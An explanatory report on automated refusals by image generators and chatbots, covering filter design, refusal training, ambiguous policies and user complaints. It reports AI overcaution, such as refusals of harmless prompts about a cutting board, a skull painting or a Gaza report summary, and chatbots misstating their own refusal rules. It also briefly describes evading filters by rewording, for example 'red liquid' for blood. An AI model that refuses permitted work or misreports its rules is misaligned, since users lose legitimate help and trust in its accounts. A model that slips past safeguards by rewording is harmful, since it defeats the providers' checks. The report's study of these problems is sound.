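# Automatic refusals by image generators and chatbots under unclear rules, and what users can do about them

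## How a request comes to be refused

Generative models learn patterns from very large collections of images or text, then produce new images or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Two examples, both released by OpenAI in 2022, are the image generator DALL-E 2 and the chatbot ChatGPT. Companies that run such systems publish rules about what people may ask for and leave most of the enforcement to software. When a prompt seems to break a rule, the system declines it within seconds, usually before any person has seen it. A refusal is any response in which the system declines all or part of a request because of its content. This excludes technical failures, such as when a chatbot can't open a damaged file.

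OpenAI built its first image filter "to err on the side of caution" and expected innocent prompts to set it off occasionally, according to its help article for early users, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?* The company suspended accounts automatically, then staff reviewed the suspensions by hand and restored access if a suspension was unjustified.

Complaints on OpenAI's user forum illustrate this caution. In a 2022 thread, *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, AlexTully described asking for an anime-style drawing of his first day in a Japanese country town, with cherry blossoms, a pachinko parlour and young women in bright clothes. He received a warning that the request might not follow the content policy and that "further policy violations may lead to an automatic suspension of your account". He removed two Japanese fashion terms and got the same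 message. Another user then found that the request went through without the pachinko parlour. Other users reported warnings for thousands of mink running on a field and for a monkey on a skateboard made of cheese, although a monkey on a skateboard and the Taj Mahal made of cheese were both accepted.

Some users guessed that the filter was a crude list of words, because one user's spelling of a dog breed contained a swear word. A few of the warnings probably came from a fault. One user got them when asking for circles and squares on an assembly line, then for prompts that DALL-E 2 itself had suggested, and later reported that everything worked again. People write to a forum when something has gone wrong, so the thread cannot show how common such warnings were, but it does show that users could work out little from them.

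### The rules behind a refusal

Three kinds of document set out what a system should refuse. The terms of service are the contract between the provider and the user. The usage policy, which is part of the terms or attached to them, lists what people may not use the service for. Some providers also publish a specification of how the model should behave, including when it should decline; OpenAI's is the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's page *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* gives two possible reasons, a conflict with the Terms of Use or Usage Policies and an apparent threat to the platform's security, and refers anyone who suspects a mistake to customer support.

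The software works from more detailed rules than the published ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), describes a written specification for each category of risk, such as erotic content, privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. OpenAI uses these specifications to train its models and to grade their answers. It treats the content policy behind them as internal, and the outside reviewers who rated answers for the paper did not see it. So even a user who studies the published rules closely may be unable to predict what the system will do.

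### One prompt on its way through DALL-E 3

A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists the safeguards around DALL-E 3, the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in October 2023. The user talked to ChatGPT, and its language model, GPT-4, wrote the prompt for the image model. OpenAI does not give the exact order of the safeguards, but a request must have met them roughly as follows. Suppose a history teacher asked for a painting of an army surgeon with blood on his apron.

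Filters outside the model checked the teacher's prompt first. One was a blocklist, a list of banned terms that OpenAI had compiled from its work on DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users. Another was an input classifier. Classifiers are programs that score a prompt or an output for how likely it is to break a rule. If the prompt matched a term on the list or scored high enough, the teacher saw a refusal and the image model never ran. A refusal made by a filter outside the model, before or after the model generates anything, is called a block. OpenAI's testers found that someone who wanted gore could get around word filters by asking for "red liquid", so the teacher, who used the plain word, was more likely to be blocked than someone who disguised the request.

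If the words passed, ChatGPT rewrote them. It added detail where the request was vague and, to fit the rules, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. A prompt for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became one for "a professional basketball player as a jockey". The user then sees a picture with no sign of where the request was changed. By the definition above, this is a refusal of part of the request, though few users would call it one. OpenAI conceded that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning even when no rule applied. In one of its examples, the rewrite of a scene of tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young woman among the potato citizens.

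ChatGPT could also decline to write the prompt. This is a trained refusal, which the model writes itself because its developer trained it to decline requests of that kind. For instance, OpenAI added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist, and also kept a blocklist of artists' names. The teacher would see the refusal as an ordinary chat message.

A last filter examined the finished picture. OpenAI had built an output classifier for racy images and extended the approach to public figures, and a picture that triggered it might never reach the user. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from prompts as mild as a person enjoying a picnic in the park, so an output filter can block a picture even when the request was harmless. To reduce this problem, when the classifier detected a racy image, the system resubmitted the prompt with a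 setting that steered the image model away from whatever had triggered the classifier. The user then received the tamer second picture.

In one test, OpenAI ran the finished system on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which includes the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest, a little over a third, produced pictures without one. Because the prompts were adversarial, these shares don't indicate how often ordinary requests are refused, but they show that ChatGPT and the image component each made a substantial share of the refusals in the test.

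Finally, the system updates the account's record without showing the user at the time. The DALL-E 2 warning referred to *further* violations, which makes sense only if the system was counting violations.

### The current image model

OpenAI has since rebuilt most of this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the chat model, whereas DALL-E 3 was a separate program that received instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a new mode in which the system reasons about a request and searches the web before it draws. The newest version dates from November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports an output of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, one false refusal (the refusal of a request that the provider's own rules allow) per thousand images would amount to four million a week.

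The card for the version just before it, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026, describes the layers of checks. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against policy and refuses it if it violates the policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the input text and images, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI trained this second model to reason about both the policy and the user's intent. The card no longer mentions blocklists. In principle, the change should help the history teacher because, unlike a word list, a model that reads the whole sentence can tell a field hospital from a torture scene.

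The error message can still be terse. In the 2026 forum thread *API Issue*, a software developer quoted one that read "your request was rejected by the safety system" and listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". That is more detail than the DALL-E 2 warning gave. The developer can at least tell from "output" that the filter flagged the picture rather than the words.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the Sunburst variant of the model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, 21.9% were blocked and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that got through. The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but 9.2% of the political ones, most of which it turned into something permissible. Because every prompt aimed at a violation, the test does not measure how often the system refuses acceptable requests. OpenAI also warns that the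 automated labels may contain errors.

### Scores and thresholds

Many of these filters score a text or image and block it if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. *OpenAI Moderation API*, a summary of the classifier service that OpenAI offers to developers, lists the outputs for each text or image: a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for every category of harm, and one overall flag. Suppose the surgeon's apron scores 0.62 for violence. The system would refuse the teacher's request for the painting at a threshold of 0.5 and allow the same request at 0.8.

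The score expresses confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how serious the content is, so a clear but trivial case can score higher than a serious but ambiguous one. Lowering the threshold catches more real violations but also blocks more harmless requests. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because no classifier separates the two groups perfectly.

OpenAI's account of the racy-image classifier for DALL-E 3 shows how much judgement goes into setting a cut-off. The company first labelled a training image as unsafe if a text filter had flagged its prompt. This worked badly because flagged prompts often produced safe images, which also means that a system that blocks on the prompt alone will refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI then used a Microsoft service that scores each image for raciness. The service also gave a yes-or-no verdict, but OpenAI found it unreliable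 for its purposes. The company instead ranked the images by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand and set its own cut-off for relabelling the data.

Pictures with one small offensive area in an otherwise innocent scene remained a problem. OpenAI made artificial examples by pasting a piece of a racy image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pieces into other pictures, so that the classifier would not just learn to spot pasting. The classifier then scored three overlapping crops of each picture and kept the highest score, so one bad crop was enough to block the picture. On 64 hard images of this type, the detection rate rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. On a broader test set, the classifier still caught about 88% of racy images, while the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. Better data made this possible; moving the threshold alone could not have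 reduced false alarms so much without missing more racy images. Wrongly flagging one harmless picture in ten is still a lot, even on a test set that may well be harder than everyday use.

Thresholds also differ between customers. Developers who call OpenAI's image models from their own programs can set moderation to "auto" or to "low", which OpenAI describes as less restrictive filtering. For text, OpenAI can return moderation scores with the answer, and it suggests that developers use them to filter the content, send it for review or intervene with the account. Thresholds can also become outdated, because the same text may receive a different score after a provider updates the classifier. *OpenAI Moderation API* therefore advises developers who rely on the scores that they may need to recalibrate. A prompt that worked last month can fail today even though no rule has changed.

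### How a model learns to refuse

A trained refusal has no such setting. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) briefly describes the usual two-step training method. First, developers show the model example prompts with ideal responses, some of which are refusals. Then the model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, human reviewers or other models rank them, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the higher-ranked one more likely. If reviewers consistently prefer a polite "no" over instructions for a burglary, the model will tend to politely refuse burglary questions and others that resemble them. Training determines how close the resemblance must be, and nobody writes that limit down.

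OpenAI's later models learn more directly from the written policy, through a method called deliberative alignment, which Yuan and colleagues build on. Developers give a model a prompt along with the relevant policy and tell it to consult the policy before answering. They record the model's reasoning and answer, use a second model to discard unsafe answers, and train on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. The model thus learns to reason about the policy without being shown it. A further round of training rewards good answers.

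Even so, the outcome can depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model with this sort of refusal training, two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both requested the same technical figures. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full. The second opened with a blunt "tell me how to", and o3 declined in one sentence. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent purpose, which the user can change with a few words, whether or not the real purpose is innocent.

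### Which kind of refusal is it?

Blocks and trained refusals come from different mechanisms, and a provider can rely on one more than the other. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured the proportions of each. A block corresponds to what the paper calls a system-level refusal, where the system stops the request and returns an error message or nothing. A trained refusal corresponds to a model-level refusal, where the model generates text that declines. The researchers ran 6,802 requests aimed at harmful content on 15 models that handle both text and images. The requests cover seven kinds of task, from plain text questions to pictures that a user edits over several turns.

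Two of the models were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5. GPT-5 refused considerably more often in every task. When the task called for text, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level, while Gemini's were mostly system-level. When the task called for an image, both gave only system-level refusals, and Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters around image generation may be the reason. This fits the developer's error message quoted above, but not all image generators behave this way. In OpenAI's test of DALL-E 3, the chatbot in front of the image model accounted for more than half of the refusals. The balance between model-level and system-level refusals seems to depend on the product that receives the request.

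The other 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Lee and colleagues, these generate output whether or not the request is safe. On text-to-image requests, judges found harmful content in 26.4% of GPT-5's results and 44.0% of Gemini's, compared with 42.6% to 73.1% for the open models. In editing over several turns, however, the open model OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures in 17.4% of cases, compared with 31.3% for GPT-5. Lee and colleagues point out that a low score may reflect a failure to follow instructions, since a model that cannot carry out a harmful edit will look safe even if it never refuses one.

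Users can find it hard to tell the two kinds apart. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. El Touny reads the refusal as a block imposed by the developer, as a refusal to share hazardous information, and as a filter on graphic material. All three readings are possible. Asking Copilot for its reasons does not settle the matter, because a chatbot's explanation is also generated text and need not match what the filter did.

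### Answers between yes and no

Refusal training teaches a model to either comply fully with a prompt or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues argue that this works for openly malicious requests but fails for dual-use ones, where the same information can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose depending on how detailed it is. Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. OpenAI used it for GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to answer directly, to give a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or to refuse with a brief reason and suggest something it can do instead.

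The reward used in training explains why the model comes to prefer one of these over another. Each answer *i* gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

In an invented example, a model answers a dual-use question and its reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A complete answer that breaks the policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.09. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation with pointers to proper sources might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards that response. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so when the model has to decline, a well-reasoned refusal with alternatives gets a higher reward than a bare one.

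OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old policy treated a prompt as grounds for refusal if it sought "advice or instructions" for something illicit, or looked too much like one that did. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about how car thieves work may get a broad overview of commonly known methods. Intent still matters, and a user who says they want to blow up a building gets a refusal even where the information would otherwise be allowed. When asked the innocent version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for a vendor.

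Yuan and colleagues tested whether safe-completion training works better than refusing, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so a better test is their comparison of two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on other prompts, with a small drop on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness, rated from 1 to 4, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones.

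That last figure is somewhat suspect. On the grading scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition and a refusal that offers safety information gets at least one point more, so a model that explains its refusals would score higher on malicious prompts almost automatically. Human judgement is better evidence. Reviewers without access to OpenAI's policy compared answers from the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the other, and rated the two about equally safe. OpenAI was studying its own models, but the preference is too large to attribute to the grading scale.

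*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a method that changes only what the model writes when it declines a request, not which requests it declines. Image generators do something roughly similar when they rewrite a prompt or try again with a tamer image. These responses make refusals harder to count because they are easier to miss than an error message. A nurse who asks about a dangerous drug dose and receives a general paragraph on safety may not notice that part of the request was declined.

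### Refusal, warning, suspension and ban

A refusal applies to one request, which the user can rephrase, drop or take to a competitor, whereas an enforcement action applies to the person or the account. In a warning, the provider tells the user that it regards a request as a violation and may act on the next one. A suspension closes the account for a time or until somebody has reviewed it. A ban closes it permanently unless the provider reverses the decision. Some measures are milder. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), OpenAI announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

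In DALL-E 2, refused prompts could quickly lead to a deactivated account. The user who started the 2022 thread *Dalle-2 "This account has been deactivated"* was on his third day with the program when the filter blocked his request for a painting of a skull against a radiant sun, meant as an image of death and rebirth. To find the offending word, he deleted large parts of the prompt and tried again, including versions without "death" and "skull". After about ten attempts, his account was deactivated. Each attempt had presumably counted as a new violation, so he could learn the rule only by risking his account. Other users advised one another to abandon any prompt that triggered a warning, and one user, AlexTully, had by then become too nervous to experiment.

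OpenAI describes a slower process for its current image models, at least for biological weapons. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse in past conversations, drawing partly on the image monitor's findings, and OpenAI says it sometimes suspends accounts when it detects a continuing pattern. Suspending someone for a pattern of misuse is fairer than suspending them for ten tries at one harmless painting, provided the reviewer can tell the two apart. In 2022 the user behind the skull prompt got his account back because someone at OpenAI happened to see his post on Twitter.

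## What makes the rules ambiguous

The user who lost his account over a painting of a skull never found out which rule he had broken. To avoid the same trouble, other users have to work out from the published rules what the system will refuse, which is difficult for several reasons.

A rule is ambiguous, for present purposes, to the extent that its readers cannot settle which requests it allows. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this idea into a number. They give a group of readers a rule and a list of concrete cases, and ask whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it. If *x̄* is the average answer, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the disagreement over that case is

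*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

and the ambiguity of the rule is the average of *d* over all the cases. Suppose ten people judge whether a rule against "disturbing" pictures permits the history teacher's army surgeon. If all ten give the same verdict, *d* is 0. If they split nine to one it is 0.36, and if they split evenly it is 1. It is also 1 if every reader is individually unable to decide. The scores only allow comparisons between rules that the same readers have applied to the same cases.

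Readers can disagree about what a rule means even when it sounds firm. Dong and colleagues wrote a set of rules with this kind of misleading tone. Their measure distinguished the rules that readers disagree about from the rest, but a language model that rated the wording directly did not.

### Vague words

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, warns that the company holds people accountable for "inappropriate use" but never defines the phrase. It may cover only the uses that the document goes on to prohibit. If it covers others, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which ones.

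OpenAI forbids showing minors material unsuitable for their age, and gives as examples "graphic self-harm, sexual, or violent content". Suppose a 15-year-old asks for a plain account of the first day of the Somme, or of how contraception works. Both answers are fine if "graphic" applies to all three kinds of content, but suspect if it applies only to self-harm. Even if it applies to all three, somebody has to decide when a description of trench wounds becomes graphic. Lawyers often call the first problem, where a phrase has two possible readings, ambiguity, and the second, where a word has an unclear boundary, vagueness. This report uses "ambiguity" for both because either can lead to a refusal.

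The image generator Midjourney has stricter rules. Its *Community Guidelines* require content to be "Safe For Work" and ask users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content". Readers would probably disagree about whether that phrase covers a firing squad in the style of Goya. Midjourney also defines gore by a list of examples, which includes severed limbs, cannibalism, blood and images of shooting or bombing someone, and ends with "pestilence, etc." Because the list includes blood, it almost certainly covers a painting of a surgeon with blood on his apron, which few people would call gore. The list is much clearer than "disturbing" but gives a worse answer in this case, and the "etc." leaves some doubt about what else counts as gore.

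Making rules more detailed helps less than one might expect. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a long document with many specific rules. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as a request for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. They then gave three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the whole *Model Spec* along with a request and an OpenAI model's answer, and had them judge whether the answer complied.

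Any two of the three judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the document's principles differently. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the requests difficult, so agreement is presumably higher on everyday requests, but disputes about refusals also tend to involve difficult ones.

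The researchers also found places where the principles contradict each other. They looked for requests on which all five of the OpenAI models they tested failed the compliance check. These made up 1.1% of a random sample and 5.1% of a sample in which the models' answers had differed widely. When five different approaches to a request all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

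### Rules in several places

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to follow the Sharing & Publication Policy, the Usage Policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". It is unclear where that last group ends, and it might include help articles. In 2025, OpenAI also had a separate page for pictures and video, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*. Its list of examples under the heading "Inappropriate and Harmful Content" was expressly open-ended. The documents also change, and OpenAI's changelog for the usage policy has 14 entries since February 2021.

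Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain a ten-point version of its community guidelines that differs from its separate Community Guidelines page. In the terms, Midjourney also says it aims to keep the service "PG-13 and family friendly". Films with the American PG-13 rating regularly show shootings and some blood, both of which the separate page classes as gore. Someone designing a poster for an action film could therefore feel safe after reading the terms and still break a rule on the page. Midjourney mentions the rating as an aim, not as a permission, but users have little else to guide them.

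Researchers who study such documents also have trouble with them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six chatbots in November 2025, a total of 21 documents. Copilot's link to its terms led to a marketing page. Gemini's terms pointed to a list of product-specific terms, and the Gemini entry on that list led back to where the researchers had started.

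For each service, a different pair of readers filled in the same questionnaire, with instructions to record only what the text stated. Across all services, the paired answers differed 86 times. They differed twice for Le Chat, the only service with all its terms in one document, and 24 times for Copilot. The gap is large, but because the readers also changed between services, it is weak evidence that spreading terms across several documents causes the confusion.

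Separate documents can also conflict. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five providers in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. They point out that under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. A patient who asks about a rash could find one OpenAI page that gives reason to expect an answer and another that gives reason to expect a refusal.

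### Rules that users cannot read

Some rules are not published. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) confirms that the company uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and that it weighs "past or repeat violations" when deciding whether to act against an account. It doesn't disclose any blocklisted words, any thresholds or how many violations lead to a suspension. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Midjourney bans certain words in prompts. Midjourney tells users that it blocks some inputs automatically, and that an input that gets through is not necessarily allowed. Users therefore can't work out the rules for certain from which prompts are blocked.

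The painting of a skull against a radiant sun breaks none of the published rules quoted so far, except possibly Midjourney's ban on disturbing pictures, which didn't apply because the user was on a different service. He apparently lost his account for exceeding an unpublished limit on blocked prompts.

OpenAI's current rules may forbid rewording a harmless prompt ten times to find the word that triggers a refusal. They ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". These bans are presumably aimed at people who attack the system, but read literally, they also cover a user who tests a safeguard this way and then gets around it.

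The published rules can also be narrower than the ones companies apply. When Davidson and colleagues collected the terms in November 2025, they recorded no general ban on sexually explicit content from OpenAI, although its image filter has a category for sexual content. In March 2026 the company released safety policies that developers can use to protect teenagers, with the caveat that they "do not reflect the full extent of internal policies", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). Pandit and colleagues found that penalties were also unclear, since all six services threatened suspension or termination but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty.

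### Clauses that leave the decision to the provider

OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Its terms also allow it to close an account if the person's use "could cause risk or harm". Midjourney may ban a user "at any time, and for any reason". Its guidelines also allow it to act against people who violate the "spirit" of the rules without doing anything explicitly prohibited.

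If a user breaks no listed rule, Midjourney could still close the account without any justification. OpenAI would need a reasonable belief that closing it protects someone, which the user could at least dispute.

Midjourney's clause is unambiguous by Dong and colleagues' measure, because readers would all agree that it lets the company ban the clown enthusiast. But it makes every other rule less useful, since a user who follows all of them can still lose the account. Companies have a reason for such clauses, because nobody can list in advance every way to misuse a new tool. OpenAI's version also covers unforeseen misuse but ties the decision to a purpose, so Midjourney's seems broader than necessary.

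### The policies of 14 tools

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) carried out two studies to find out how common these problems are, one of companies' policies and one of users' complaints. The policy study covered 14 web-based tools from companies headquartered in the United States. Claude and You.com generated text. CivitAI, Craiyon, DreamStudio, Firefly and Midjourney generated images. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, NovelAI, Perplexity AI and xAI did both.

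The researchers collected the policies in September 2024, and those of Meta AI and xAI in December. They saved 51 web pages, 44 of which contained rules on content. At least two of three researchers coded each document, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

| What the policies contain | Tools, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| A ban on getting around the system's restrictions | 14 |
| Rules on what users may generate | 13 |
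| Rules on what users may enter | 10 |
| Rules on sharing or reusing the results | 12 |
| A statement that users are ultimately responsible | 12 |
| Any mention of automated detection | 7 |
| Any mention of human review | 5 |
| Blocking, removal or similar measures against content | 10 |
| Account measures tied specifically to generated content | 5 |
| Warnings to users | 3 |
| A way to report bad output, apart from copyright claims | 5 |
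| A clear route of appeal outside the courts | 5 |

Every tool except NovelAI had rules against harmful content, violations of other people's rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent content. Only CivitAI had a dedicated place for its content rules. The other companies spread theirs over terms of service, usage policies and help pages. They also often used "content" to mean both prompts and results, so readers could not always tell which one a rule covered.

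The companies gave much less detail about enforcement. Adobe, which makes Firefly, wrote only that it would use "available technologies, vendors, or processes" to flag output. Most appeals concerned account restrictions, not blocked requests, and only three tools invited feedback on a questionable block. DreamStudio, whose model blurred images it classified as offensive, advised dissatisfied users to try a different prompt.

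Gao and colleagues searched the sites by hand and may have missed some pages. The policies have also changed since the researchers collected them. OpenAI alone has revised its usage policy three times, and the current version does tell users that they can appeal.

### What users reported

For the second study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024. The forums covered six tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity AI). A search for 16 words such as "ban", "censor", "filter" and "appeal" found 5,185 posts. The researchers kept the 1,123 posts about moderation of creative work, such as fiction and art, which had 33,465 comments. They then drew 130 of these posts at random, with 3,839 comments, and at least two people coded each. They found no new themes after about the halfway point.

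They found examples on all six tools of the filters stopping malicious requests, including requests for pornography, scams and hate speech. For three tools, they also found users who were pleased that the filters did this. One was glad that OpenAI's image generator refused to make fake pornographic pictures that could be used as evidence of adultery.

Users' complaints fell into six groups, but only one applied to all six tools, which was that the systems ignored the context of a task. Claude refused to help with a story in which a bank robber kicks puppies, and Midjourney rejected Halloween pictures because the prompt contained "blood". Gemini refused to draw the 6th Army besieging King's Landing, on the grounds that the army is real and the city is fictional. Users argued that television and books for young teenagers routinely contain worse.

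Users of five tools reported that harmless prompts set off the filters. Midjourney refused to generate a kitchen scene with a cutting board, apparently because of the word "cutting". ChatGPT's image generator flagged "headshot" in a request for a portrait, and Gemini refused to draw a mother and child, then drew the mother alone. One person stopped using OpenAI's image generator after too many warnings "for nothing".

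Five tools also made inconsistent decisions. Copilot blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but allowed one of Nightwing and Starfire, though all four characters come from the same comic-book publisher. People came up with theories to explain this. One ChatGPT user suspected that the system was harder on friends who constantly tried to break it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistency to bias and randomness in the software.

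Five tools gave users poor explanations. Some users received only a generic notice. Others asked the chatbot for a reason and got nonsense or a reply that it didn't know. ChatGPT, for example, could not explain why one of four pencil sketches of foxes had disappeared.

Users of three tools complained that the policies themselves were unclear, and several wanted companies to publish their lists of banned words. Users of three tools also described slow or useless appeals. One waited five months to get an OpenAI account back, and a Midjourney user who appealed received another automated message about community standards.

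These counts record how many tools had at least one such complaint, not how often things went wrong. The search terms favoured people with a grievance, and satisfied users rarely post about moderation. The sample included 38 posts from the ChatGPT forum but only one, with three comments, from Perplexity AI's, so a finding for "six out of six tools" rests on very little evidence about Perplexity AI. All the posts predate the current systems. The study is better evidence for the kinds of failure than for their frequency, and it is convincing about the kinds because the same ones appear on tools from different companies.

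### Asking the model for its rules

A user who cannot find a rule might ask the chatbot what it will refuse. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested how reliable the answer is for four models released in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

Mittal asked each model five questions about each of 45 categories of risky request. The questions covered the model's default response, its conditions for refusing, its conditions for complying, the effect of framing (such as a fictional or professional setting), and a one-sentence statement of the policy. Another model sorted the answers into types. An absolute rule has no exceptions, a conditional rule has stated exceptions, and an adaptive rule also depends on framing. Answers too vague to test were classed as opaque.

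Each model then received 11,874 test prompts in fresh conversations that didn't mention those answers, for a total of 47,496 observations. Most of the prompts came from a set of 450 harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions of them. The consistency score is the share of testable prompts on which the model's behavior matched its stated rule.

| Model | Absolute rules, of 45 | Opaque answers, of 45 | Consistency score |
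|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 |

The models' usual failure was to claim an absolute rule against a type of request and then comply with such requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it refused all religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked and complied with all ten of the original prompts in that category. The most consistent model, o4-mini, often would not describe its rules at all, and answered the question about hate speech with "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." The four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories, so knowing one chatbot's rules does little to help a user predict another's.

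Rewording harmful prompts made the models less likely to refuse them. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts and 23% of the reworded ones, and even o4-mini's refusal rate fell from 94% to 75%.

Mittal concedes that the questions may have pushed the models towards more absolute answers, which would exaggerate the gap. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, also sorted the rules, though a second judge agreed with 86.7% of its classifications. A larger limitation here is that all 14,072 mismatches came from the harmful prompts. The audit shows that models refuse less often than they say they do, but it provides little evidence about harmless requests that they refuse unexpectedly. Still, a user who asked DeepSeek-V3.1 about religious posts would have received the wrong rule.

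### The fair-notice argument

American constitutional law has a doctrine for rules that people cannot understand. A court may strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" because, in a phrase that Dong and colleagues quote, people of common intelligence "cannot be required to guess" at its meaning. The doctrine restrains governments, not software companies. But the moral idea behind it is not confined to governments, and it yields a simple argument about refusals:

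1. Nobody should be penalised under a rule they could not have known.
2. Users cannot know the rules that image generators and chatbots apply.
3. So penalties under those rules are unfair.

The first premise is hard to reject because people are supposed to be penalized for their choices, and someone who could not have known the rule could not have chosen to follow it.

The second premise is too strong. Any user can know that OpenAI prohibits sexual images of children, so a person who loses an account for requesting them cannot complain about a lack of notice. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, for some requests, a careful user who had read everything the provider published still could not have known that the request would count as a violation. The skull painting is one such request, and Midjourney's cutting board is probably another. The conclusion then applies only to penalties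 for requests like these.

This narrower argument rests mostly on unpublished rules. A patient reader can find rules scattered across documents, and a vague word at least warns people that they are near a boundary. Anyone who asks for a depiction of a firing squad can guess that "disturbing" might apply. But users can't find out what is on an unpublished blocklist by reading the published rules.

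Providers can reply that exact rules help people evade them, which is true of some rules. A published blocklist would make it easier to find substitutes such as "red liquid" for "blood". Gao and colleagues seem to underrate this risk when they recommend publishing complete lists of banned words.

But a provider can publish a rule while keeping its detection methods secret. Police post the speed limit but may hide the cameras, and a driver who stayed within the limit should not be fined because a camera misfired. Similarly, OpenAI can fairly keep its blocklist private if a match only leads to a check against the published rule. Secrecy becomes unfair when the match itself counts as the violation, as apparently happened with the skull painting. A clear warning before the violation that closes an account would give honest users notice without telling evaders how many attempts they have.

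Another reply is that broad standards are better for users because they allow for context. Dong and colleagues point out that flexible wording lets rules adapt to unforeseen circumstances and leaves officials room to treat different cases differently. For example, Midjourney's list rules out the army surgeon because of the blood, whereas You.com's ban on "gratuitous violence" would allow him. Many of the Reddit users wanted both precise rules and more attention to context, and a company cannot always give them both.

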